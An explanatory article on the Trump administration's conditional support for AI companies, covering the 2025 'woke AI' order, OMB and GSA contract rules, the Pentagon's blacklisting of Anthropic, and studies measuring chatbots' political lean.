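# Political conditions on US government support for AI companies, and the administration's conflict with Anthropic

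## What does it mean for a government to support AI companies on conditions?

Since 2025 the United States government has treated American artificial intelligence companies as national assets. President Donald Trump's administration buys their products, opens federal land to their data centres and promotes their exports, but it also sets conditions. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (the woke AI order), which limits federal agencies to politically neutral language models, the programs that answer questions and write text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. In early 2026 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War) demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon blacklisted it, and the two sides went to court.

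Conditional patronage is government support (contracts, access, favourable policy, public endorsement) that a company keeps only while it meets political or contractual conditions. Taken literally, this definition also covers a contract for office chairs, since every buyer sets terms and a government spending public money has to set more than most. The definition therefore needs a further criterion to distinguish patronage from ordinary purchasing.

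The subject of a contract term helps only a little in judging whether the term is reasonable, since a buyer can have good reason to want even a term about politics. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, has written a standard clause for AI contracts, mandatory from October 19, 2026. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reported that the clause protects government data, including records that reveal how an agency operates. A bank would ask the same of a supplier. The clause also reserves a right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw this as a possible pretext for turning vendors away over their views, but also thought the government should test models for bias.

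Ordinary purchasing and conditional patronage differ more clearly in what happens to a company that declines the buyer's terms. In ordinary purchasing, the company loses the sale but keeps its other customers. Under conditional patronage, other agencies also stop buying, officials with no part in the contract attack the company, or the buyer presses third parties to drop it. If the Pentagon only preferred a model without usage restrictions (the limits a developer sets on what customers may do with its model), it would be a demanding customer. But a supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it bars them from specified government work. Unless the danger is real, the government is using the designation to punish the company for refusing to sell on its terms.

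### What the government can give or withhold

Contracts are the most obvious favour, though they can be worth little money. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that under OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals, Anthropic had been offering Claude to agencies at $1 per user and Google had been offering its Gemini models at $0.47 per agency. Companies can hardly be making these deals for the revenue. Approved-vendor status gives officials access to a company's model, and they may come to depend on it and later pay more. Approval to work on the Pentagon's classified networks is scarcer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a new national security memorandum records that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to work on those networks.

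Export and energy policy have a broader effect than any contract. *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* (Crouse, 2025) describes two other orders that Trump signed on the same day as the woke AI order. One set up a programme to sell American AI abroad, in which officials choose among companies' proposals and the winners become eligible for federal financing. The other speeds up permits for data centres and has officials look for sites on former industrial land and military bases. The federal government can also shield developers from state law. In 2025 Congress debated a ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and Anthropic lobbied against the ban.

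The government can also support companies without spending money, by giving them access and praise. On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted a White House lunch for the heads of the leading AI companies. He praised the executives repeatedly and posted the seating chart, which showed Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia on his right and Elon Musk on his left (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

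These favours differ in how well they work as leverage. A federal bar on state AI laws would protect every developer, including one that had lobbied against it, so the government could not withhold that protection from Anthropic alone. But it can deny a single company a contract, a security approval, export financing or a lunch invitation. Evidence about conditional patronage therefore has to come mostly from favours that can be denied to one company.

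### Conditions on the model, the customer and the company

A condition may concern what a model says, what the customer may do with it, or what the company says in public. People on both sides of the dispute tend not to distinguish between these three kinds.

The woke AI order sets a condition on output. GSA's clause keeps a reduced version of that condition. Will found that the agency had cut the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the text, but contractors must still hand over related testing documents on request.

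The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept a condition on use, an all-lawful-uses term that lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose regardless of the developer's usage restrictions. The memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 extends such conditions beyond the sale. According to the White House, it directs agencies to ensure that no company can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on without prior approval.

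Conditions on public speech are the hardest to document because officials don't need to write them into a contract. At the September lunch, the companies signed a voluntary safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as press ahead, "project optimism" and police yourselves, though the optimism is Basu's interpretation. The terms that Rugaber and colleagues reported are internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the results, and none of them restricts what executives can tell journalists. Pressure on speech is easier to see outside the accord. Earlier that month, Trump had announced an "AI Force", and Curi (2026), in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, described him as trying to recast people who want to slow AI development as "doomers". Being called names by a president is unpleasant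 for a company, but it amounts to a condition only if some favour depends on avoiding it.

A company can meet one of the three conditions and fail another. Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a language model to a federal police agency. Asked about abortion or gun control, the model sets out the main positions and picks none of them. This satisfies the agency's testers, so Larkfield has met the condition on output. However, its acceptable use policy forbids customers to track named people without a warrant. The agency's lawyers believe that some of this tracking is lawful, and they want the restriction removed. If Larkfield keeps the restriction, it fails the condition on use.

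Suppose Larkfield deletes the restriction. A month later, its chief executive tells a Senate committee that Congress should license the most powerful models. A White House official calls the executive a "doomer", and the agency lets the contract lapse. Larkfield has lost the business because of the testimony, even though its model and the contract terms haven't changed. A rival's executives might flatter the president and accept every lawful use, but its chatbot might fail the output test because it lectures users on politics.

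The distinction matters because people can use the label for one kind of condition in a dispute about another. In January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would take on the Grok model from Musk's company xAI, he decried "woke AI", a complaint about what models say. The Pentagon's ongoing dispute with Anthropic that month was about how models are used, specifically for lethal force and surveillance. The distinction also matters legally, because the First Amendment protects what an executive tells the Senate much more clearly than it protects a company's preferred wording in a supply contract.

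### Who is involved

David Sacks, a technology investor, ran AI policy at the White House as "AI and crypto czar". Curi reported that he left in March 2026 but still advises Trump and argues for light regulation. Jay Clayton now holds the central post. He became director of national intelligence on August 3 (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). In October, Trump also put him in charge of the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force on AI that answers to the president and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton kept his AI duties when he became interim head of the White House cyber office in November (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026).

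The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns presidential orders into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought heads it, according to *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026). GSA negotiates the government-wide deals. At the Pentagon, Hegseth is secretary and Emil Michael is chief technology officer. Curi called Michael the face of the fight with Anthropic. Michael also sits on Clayton's task force, so one party to the contract dispute helps shape general AI policy.

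The companies are frontier AI developers, meaning that they build the most capable general-purpose models.

- Anthropic makes Claude, and its chief executive is Dario Amodei. It is a safety-minded developer: it publicly stresses severe risks from AI, supports binding rules and restricts some uses of its models. The phrase describes a stance and passes no verdict on conduct.
- OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT.
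- Google, under Sundar Pichai, makes Gemini.
- xAI, which Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX, makes Grok.

These stances can shift. On the day of the White House lunch, Altman told a television interviewer that OpenAI was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model, a position that might have been associated with Anthropic a year earlier.

Anthropic and the administration are opponents in court, so their claims about each other are evidence of their positions. Those claims need support from documents, judges or outside reporters before anyone should treat them as fact.

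### The race with China

The administration's official reason for supporting AI companies is competition with China. On January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave officials 180 days to draw up a plan for AI (AI Law Wiki, *America's AI Action Plan*). They published the AI Action Plan on July 23, with 90 proposed actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, wrote that the plan aims for supremacy in the race with China and assumes that national security depends on AI dominance. In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House's announcement (2025). On September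 29, 2026, the day of the White House lunch, Trump said that the contest would have a winner and a loser, and no "second place".

If winning a contest over AI depends on a few companies, helping them starts to look like defence spending. The same reasoning makes it harder for a company to decline some military work, because it then appears to be withholding a weapon during the contest.

But the race also makes punishing a leading developer more harmful to the government, because blacklisting the company deprives the government's own forces of a leading model. An administration that believes in the race and does this anyway must have another strong motive, and the dispute with Anthropic is largely about what that motive was. The government says it was concerned about reliability. In its June 2026 fact sheet, the White House complained that the previous administration's policy had created "dangerous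 single-vendor dependencies" that left troops exposed. Anthropic says officials wanted to punish it for speaking up.

### The claim to test

For government favour to protect only the companies that conform, companies that accept the conditions must keep their support and companies that refuse must lose it.

The simplest evidence that support is not conditional would be a company that refused the government's terms and kept its support, and there is some evidence of this kind. In October 2026, with its Pentagon lawsuit still running, Anthropic secured a new OneGov agreement that gives agencies 40% off its usage-based prices. Wilkinson wrote that the company's relations elsewhere in government appeared solid. The deal follows the pricing model that OpenAI had adopted in an agreement a month earlier (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). OpenAI had taken Pentagon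 work on terms that Anthropic rejected, so the civilian purchasing agency was treating a company that accepted those terms and one that refused them in much the same way. Amodei also signed the September accord at the same table as his rivals.

However, GSA may never have asked Anthropic for what Anthropic refused the Pentagon. If so, the discount shows only that each agency enforces its own conditions, and the claim would have to be made separately for each agency and each favour.

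If officials turned on a company that had accepted all their demands, that would also be evidence against the idea that support is conditional. An apparent punishment might have an ordinary explanation, such as a security flaw, a high price or a weaker product. Likewise, apparent obedience is weak evidence of pressure if the company agreed with the condition before anyone imposed it. Crouse noted in July 2025, for example, that xAI had already positioned Grok as anti-woke. A change that follows a demand is stronger evidence, especially if the company had publicly defended the opposite position.

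There are few cases. A single company that refused the conditions and kept all its support would disprove the claim that the government supports only companies that accept them. One company losing its support after refusing shows that this can happen, but not whether it would happen to the next company that refuses.

### Timeline

- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan.
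- **July 23, 2025:** The White House publishes the plan, and Trump signs the woke AI order.
- **October 2025:** Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering in pursuit of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by a company to serve its own interests.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic refuses the all-lawful-uses term, and Hegseth moves to designate it a supply chain risk.
- **March 2026:** Anthropic sues, and Judge Rita Lin in California issues a preliminary injunction against the government.
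- **April 2026:** A federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a separate designation of the company.
- **May 2026:** The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.
- **August 2026:** Lin rules that the blacklisting was illegal.
- **September 29, 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord.
- **October 27, 2026:** GSA announces its expanded agreement with Anthropic.

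## What did the 2025 order against "woke AI" require of companies that sell to the government?

Under the woke AI order, federal agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor that breaks the resulting contract terms can lose the contract and have to pay for the removal of its product. But officials later asked vendors mostly for paperwork, and the wording about ideology was much reduced in GSA's final contract clause.

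### The text of the order

The official version, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), fills little more than two pages. In its statement of purpose, Trump argued that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to get information, and that developers who build "ideological biases or social agendas" into models make the answers less accurate. He singled out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), ordinarily a name for programmes that aim to widen opportunities for minority groups, as among the most "pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies. For AI, the order defines DEI to include four things:

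- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent races and sexes
- incorporating concepts like critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

Trump gave three examples without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so was the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three examples involve pictures, but the binding part of the order covers only models that answer in natural language.

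The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle combines two rules that are not quite consistent. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find them.

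Under the exception, a model can write a speech in favour of gun control if a user asks for one. A developer can also deliberately give its model a political slant without breaking the ban on encoded judgments, as long as it is open about the slant. Trump directed OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user types), the model's specifications or its test results. Where practicable, agencies are to avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. On a literal reading, an openly partisan model could satisfy the rule on encoded judgments and still fail to be a neutral tool, and the order does not settle which rule takes precedence.

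Trump also told OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors take different approaches. OMB was to make exceptions, as appropriate, for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, weapons and military command. The order therefore has little effect on the military uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over.

The order directs agency heads to require compliance with the principles in every new contract for a language model. If a vendor breaches that requirement and does not fix the problem within a "reasonable period to cure", the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where they can. The order does not cover sales to other customers, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the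 functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

### What OMB told agencies to collect

OMB had 120 days to turn this into guidance, which ran out on November 20, 2025. It issued memo M-26-04 three weeks late, on December 11. The memo, by Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, treats compliance mainly as a matter of documents. For every language model they buy, agencies must request four things:

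- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

Large developers publish most of this anyway. The memo requires agencies to see the acceptable use policy but gives them no power to override it. The Pentagon dispute was about the restrictions in that kind of policy.

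An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because members of the public will use the model, can ask for further disclosures. These include the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any training steps that affect factual accuracy. The agency can also ask how the vendor tested for bias and what the results were. Vought's example was a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. Other disclosures cover controls that let the customer adjust the model, and changes that a reseller made to someone else's model. Vendors may also have to disclose any training that took place abroad and any changes they made to comply with a foreign government's regulations.

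In a memo, Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". This label helps an agency justify terminating a contract for default, but the memo reserves termination for a vendor that "refuses to take corrective action" after the agency identifies a breach. A vendor whose model gives a biased answer should therefore avoid termination if it then fixes the model.

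The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and create a process for staff to report offending outputs. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too where practicable. It also extends the documentation requirements to image and voice generators, again where practicable, which partly covers the failures Trump had cited to justify the order. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB decides otherwise, while the order has no expiry date.

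Vought restated both principles almost word for word. The order prohibits manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", but Vought left out "such as DEI" without giving a reason, and the memo doesn't mention DEI anywhere else. The change makes the rule look more even-handed. But a budget office memo cannot amend a presidential order, so an official who wanted to treat DEI as the main target could still cite Trump's text.

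### GSA's contract clause, from March to October

GSA then had to write the requirement into contracts. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001, that went well beyond the order. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to grant the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use its AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a request because of the contractor's "discretionary policies", although the contractor would not have had to retrain the model.

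This is an all-lawful-uses term, and Anthropic had refused such a term at the Pentagon the month before. According to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause to all new and existing contracts on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals from which agencies buy. If GSA had done so, a developer that insisted on its usage restrictions would have had trouble selling to civilian agencies as well as to the military. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, described the draft as reversing a decade of GSA efforts to accommodate commercial software terms.

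The March draft's neutrality rules were also stricter than the order's. The draft gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma, but left out the exception for judgments that the user asked for or could readily find. It also gave companies no period to fix violations, although Trump had required one.

After heavy criticism from industry, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and published a new draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reported that GSA had removed the lawful-purpose licence, the ban on refusals and the reference to DEI. The government could now use a model only for the purposes of the particular contract, and could use only the commercially available features it needed for them. The new draft was stricter on neutrality. Contractors previously had to make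 "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model complied, and now they had to "ensure" it. The draft listed places where ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and system prompts.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause. Many complained that the agency was holding the wrong company responsible, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, argued that contractors who run another company's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data analytics company that offers other developers' models on its own platform, called the assumption that it could vouch for them "fundamentally flawed and irrational". It urged GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that it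 conflicted with the Trump administration's own priorities. BSA, a software trade group, considered the neutrality principles infeasible.

GSA responded to the complaints by rewriting the clause again. Large suppliers had openly opposed a condition that came from the president's own order, and the agency made concessions. This contrasts with the Pentagon's response to Anthropic, although the suppliers were using a procedure that exists for objections, and many objected together.

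According to the procurement blog Inside Government Contracts, GSA announced the final version on September 28, 2026. It is a class deviation, a departure from an agency's standing purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it from October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the final version dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factually and prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The policy therefore keeps a weaker form of the truth-seeking principle, but little of the neutrality principle beyond the government's right to test for ideological content and the vendor's duty to supply documents.

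| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes of the contract | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals under vendor policies | Not allowed | No ban | No reported return of the ban |
| DEI | An example of a dogma | No mention | No list of principles |
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality and truthfulness | "Ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual answers |
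| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | All reasonable costs | Up to a cap in each contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The final text omits the DEI wording. It very probably omits the all-lawful-uses term too, since GSA removed that term in June and Will's account of the later changes does not mention its return. Restoring it would have alarmed the contractors who welcomed the final text.

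*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause takes precedence over any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. But the clause overrides a usage restriction only where the two conflict, and without the lawful-purpose licence, it contains much less that a restriction could conflict with.

GSA had considered demanding the same term that Anthropic refused at the Pentagon. After hearing objections, it had apparently dropped the demand for all vendors by the time it agreed its October discount with Anthropic.

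### A bid, a complaint and a cure

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company whose model stays neutral on abortion and gun control, bids for a $2 million contract to supply a chatbot that answers the public's questions about labour law. Larkfield gives the agency its acceptable use policy, a model card, a user guide and an email address for complaints. Because the public will use the chatbot, the agency also asks for the system prompt and the results of paired-prompt tests. In these tests, Larkfield asks the model matching questions about each party's policies and compares the answers. The differences are small, and Larkfield wins the contract.

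Four months later, a user asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Economists disagree, but the chatbot answers with a flat no and adds that people who oppose an increase do not care about the poor. The user complains. The agency runs its own tests and finds the same slant on several other questions.

One bad answer does not by itself breach the final clause, since Larkfield only has to make reasonable efforts and can point to its tests. But the agency can suspend the chatbot the same day, with no time limit and without proving a breach. For a vendor paid by usage, this may be the more serious threat.

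Larkfield traces the slant to campaign leaflets that an engineer had added to the chatbot's reference library. It deletes them and repeats the tests. This counts as a cure, so the agency switches the chatbot back on and the matter ends.

Suppose Larkfield refuses to delete the leaflets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained that the June draft required the contracting officer to send a specific written notice and disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding and correct the problem. Whatever the final clause says, Trump's order still requires a reasonable period for the vendor to correct it. When that period ends, the agency terminates the contract for cause. Removing the chatbot and moving its records to a rival product costs $700,000. Larkfield's share is capped at 25% of $2 million, so it pays $500,000 and the agency pays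 the other $200,000. Under the March draft, Larkfield could have owed the full $700,000 without first getting a chance to fix the problem.

If Larkfield had deliberately put a pro-union instruction in its system prompt and published the prompt, it could also argue that users had ready access to the judgment, which the order permits. The agency could cite the same principle and reply that a pro-union chatbot is not a neutral tool.

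After the termination, Larkfield can still sell to banks, universities and state governments, and no official has told them to stop buying. Other federal agencies have to apply the same principles, so a finding of bias at one may well hurt Larkfield's chances of selling to another. Still, the penalty is mostly limited to the product and the contract, as it would be in ordinary purchasing. The clause as it stood in October 2026 is a weak tool for conditional patronage unless officials apply it selectively.

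### Is the order itself neutral?

The case for the order starts from a buyer's ordinary right to reject a faulty product. An agency could reject mapping software that put cities in the wrong state, and a model that draws the Founding Fathers inaccurately has made a similar kind of error. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures much like those in Trump's first example. Google suspended Gemini's images of people and admitted that its efforts to show a range of people had gone wrong. Because the errors came from a design decision, they are a reasonable subject for a contract term. An agency that offers the public a chatbot also has good reason to keep it out of party politics, since citizens will take its answers as the government's own.

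But Google had withdrawn the feature seventeen months before Trump signed the order, under pressure from ordinary users and critics. A defender of the order can fairly answer that a contract term guards against a repeat, but that is a much better argument for a rule about accuracy than for one about ideology.

Critics' main objection is that an order which names one side's ideas as dogma cannot claim to be neutral. Its definition of DEI mixes plain faults, such as suppressing facts, with concepts that scholars study and dispute. One of these, unconscious bias, is a research topic in psychology. A model that explains it and gives the evidence for and against it is doing what an encyclopaedia does, but an unfriendly reader could say that the developer had "incorporated" the concept. If a Democratic president required neutral models, free of "ideological dogmas such as nationalism", and defined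 nationalism to include concepts like border security and parental rights, Republicans would not accept that order as neutral.

Defenders of the order have two decent replies. One is that the text mentions DEI only as an example, and the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" applies equally to a model that promotes conservative views. The other is that a rule aimed at the errors models make will look lopsided if the errors are lopsided, which depends on how models lean when researchers test them. Neither reply explains why the order needed to name a single example. OMB dropped the mention of DEI within five months and GSA dropped it in June 2026, and the requirement still made sense without it. The criticism therefore seems right about Trump's text but considerably weaker about what a GSA vendor now has to do.

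The other main complaint, which has lasted longer, is vagueness. Trump's order does not rank truth-seeking and neutrality, which can conflict. If a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, for example, the accurate answer is no, which pleases one party more than the other. Vought came closest to ranking them in a footnote about an easy case, which suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

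Some of the vagueness is deliberate and helps vendors, who can choose their own method of complying. Trump told OMB not to over-prescribe, and officials and contractors already work with vague standards in procurement law, such as "reasonable efforts". But vagueness also gives officials discretion over what to object to. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that GSA's edits reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought that even the final wording left an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though with much less scope for political abuse than the earlier drafts. That seems about right, since an official who wanted to punish a company could now do little with the neutrality language and more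 with the right to suspend a model at any time.

### Earlier American rules, and China's

Trump built the "woke AI" order on Executive Order 13960, which he signed in December 2020 and which called for agencies to use AI that is lawful, accurate, reliable, secure and accountable. In 2024, President Joe Biden's budget office went further. It issued memos that required agencies to check for discrimination in AI that affects people's rights, such as systems used in decisions about benefits or hiring, and to stop using systems that did not meet its minimum safeguards. The Trump administration replaced those memos in April 2025.

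Biden's rules also reflected a view of fairness, so a supporter of the woke AI order could say, with some justification, that Trump only replaced one set of values with another. But the 2024 rules were mainly about how a system treats people, such as whether it wrongly denies benefits to one group more often than to another. The neutrality principle is about the opinions in a model's text, which are harder to measure and closer to political speech.

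China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert the state. Services that could sway public opinion must undergo a government security assessment. These duties cover the whole public market and prescribe an official ideology, whereas the American order forbids vendors to favour one. An American developer that rejects the neutrality principle loses federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else.

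The two systems do share a weakness, since both rely on officials to decide which content is ideologically unacceptable. Under Vought's longer disclosure list, an American agency could require a vendor to disclose any changes it had made to a model to satisfy Chinese censors.

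## Did the neutrality rule change how models answer or which ones the government buys?

OMB and GSA let vendors choose how to show that a model is neutral, so the evidence on the "woke AI" order's effects comes from tests that developers and outside researchers devised. By those tests, the mainstream chatbots did not clearly move to the right after July 2025. Grok did, though xAI had begun pushing it that way before Trump signed the order. The government kept approving Grok for federal use despite some of the most notorious chatbot outputs of 2025.

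### How evaluators measure political bias

Anthropic tests its models with paired prompts, as the invented company Larkfield did with its labour-law chatbot. Larkfield might ask its model for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and, in a separate conversation, for one against it. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a second model, the grader, compares the essays' evidence and persuasiveness and rates the first as better, the second as better, or the two as similarly helpful.

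Suppose the essay for the increase cites three studies and the essay against it cites two. The grader assigns a 30% probability that the first essay is better, 8% that the second is better, and 62% that they are similarly helpful. The pair counts as even-handed because 62% exceeds the 50% threshold. The grader also rates how heavily each essay hedges, from 1 to 5. It assigns a 15% probability that one essay deserves a 4 or 5 and a 25% probability that the other does, so the pair does not count as presenting opposing views. If Larkfield runs 1,350 pairs and 1,269 pass on even-handedness, its even-handedness score is 94%.

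The threshold hides small, consistent leans. If the grader gave every pair 62%, Larkfield would score 100%, even if the model wrote a slightly better essay for the left each time. The overall score also doesn't show which side fared worse in the pairs that failed.

Evaluators also count refusals. A model that refuses every political question is perfectly even-handed but not very useful, and an average refusal rate can hide which users get refused. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. A scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without adopting their view, and almost never answered anyone else. Grok agreed with conservatives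 and gave liberals centrist answers. Paired prompts that include no information about the user would miss these differences.

People can also rate answers for slant. Harrison (2025) described a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reported that this was true to some degree of all 24 models in the study. These ratings measure perceived slant, which matters for trust, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it.

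Model graders are cheaper and more consistent than people. In Anthropic's checks, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But most pairs were even-handed, which makes agreement easy. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.55 for the two models. They applied somewhat different standards of fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, and Claude failed such pairs.

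### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On October 9, 2025, eleven weeks after the order, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which describes an evaluation using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older o3 and GPT-4o models had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity the most.

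OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The share is low partly because most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic followed on November 13 with *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which compares six models on 1,350 prompt pairs across 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, about level with the best rivals and ahead of GPT-5 at 89%. It refused 3% of requests. The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite fair, because Claude ran with its latest system prompt and GPT-5 ran without one, and Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably affect the score. However, Gemini also ran without a system prompt and scored slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic released its prompts and code so that others could check the work.

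### What outside researchers found

Comparing models from before and after the order would be the most direct evidence, but it is hard to do. Chatbots change often, and researchers typically cannot go back and test earlier versions (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* avoided this problem by giving seven chatbots the same political quizzes, with the same wording, that another researcher had used in 2024. The mainstream models that answered were still left of centre, with no meaningful shift to the right. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz, but a Pew Research Center quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Timoneda also found that Grok had changed on abortion: Grok 3, which predates the order, accommodated both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

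OpenAI's models may even have moved left. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass test to three generations of them. In English, the economic score went from −1.9 for GPT-4o to −3.7 for GPT-5.2 (negative numbers mean left). However, these averages include answers that the models gave while playing Argentine political characters, so they only roughly indicate what an American official would see. *Changing Tunes*, by contrast, tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks on 200 questions and found a small drift to the right, often when a new version came out. It had no comparison group of models outside the order's reach, so it cannot attribute the drift to politics.

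Most studies of models in 2026 found that they lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of eight models leaned left and that Grok leaned slightly right, though not by a statistically significant margin. But the size of the lean depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported a *Washington Post* investigation in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, on the forum LessWrong, reran the test for two models. The newspaper had limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side, and had included questions about ideas that few people in either party support, such as conquering territory for resources. Without the newspaper's instructions and those questions, one-sided answers became much rarer.

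| Developer | Even-handed pairs, Anthropic's test | Left-only answers, *Post* test | Left-only answers, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Not rerun |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | Not rerun |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0% |
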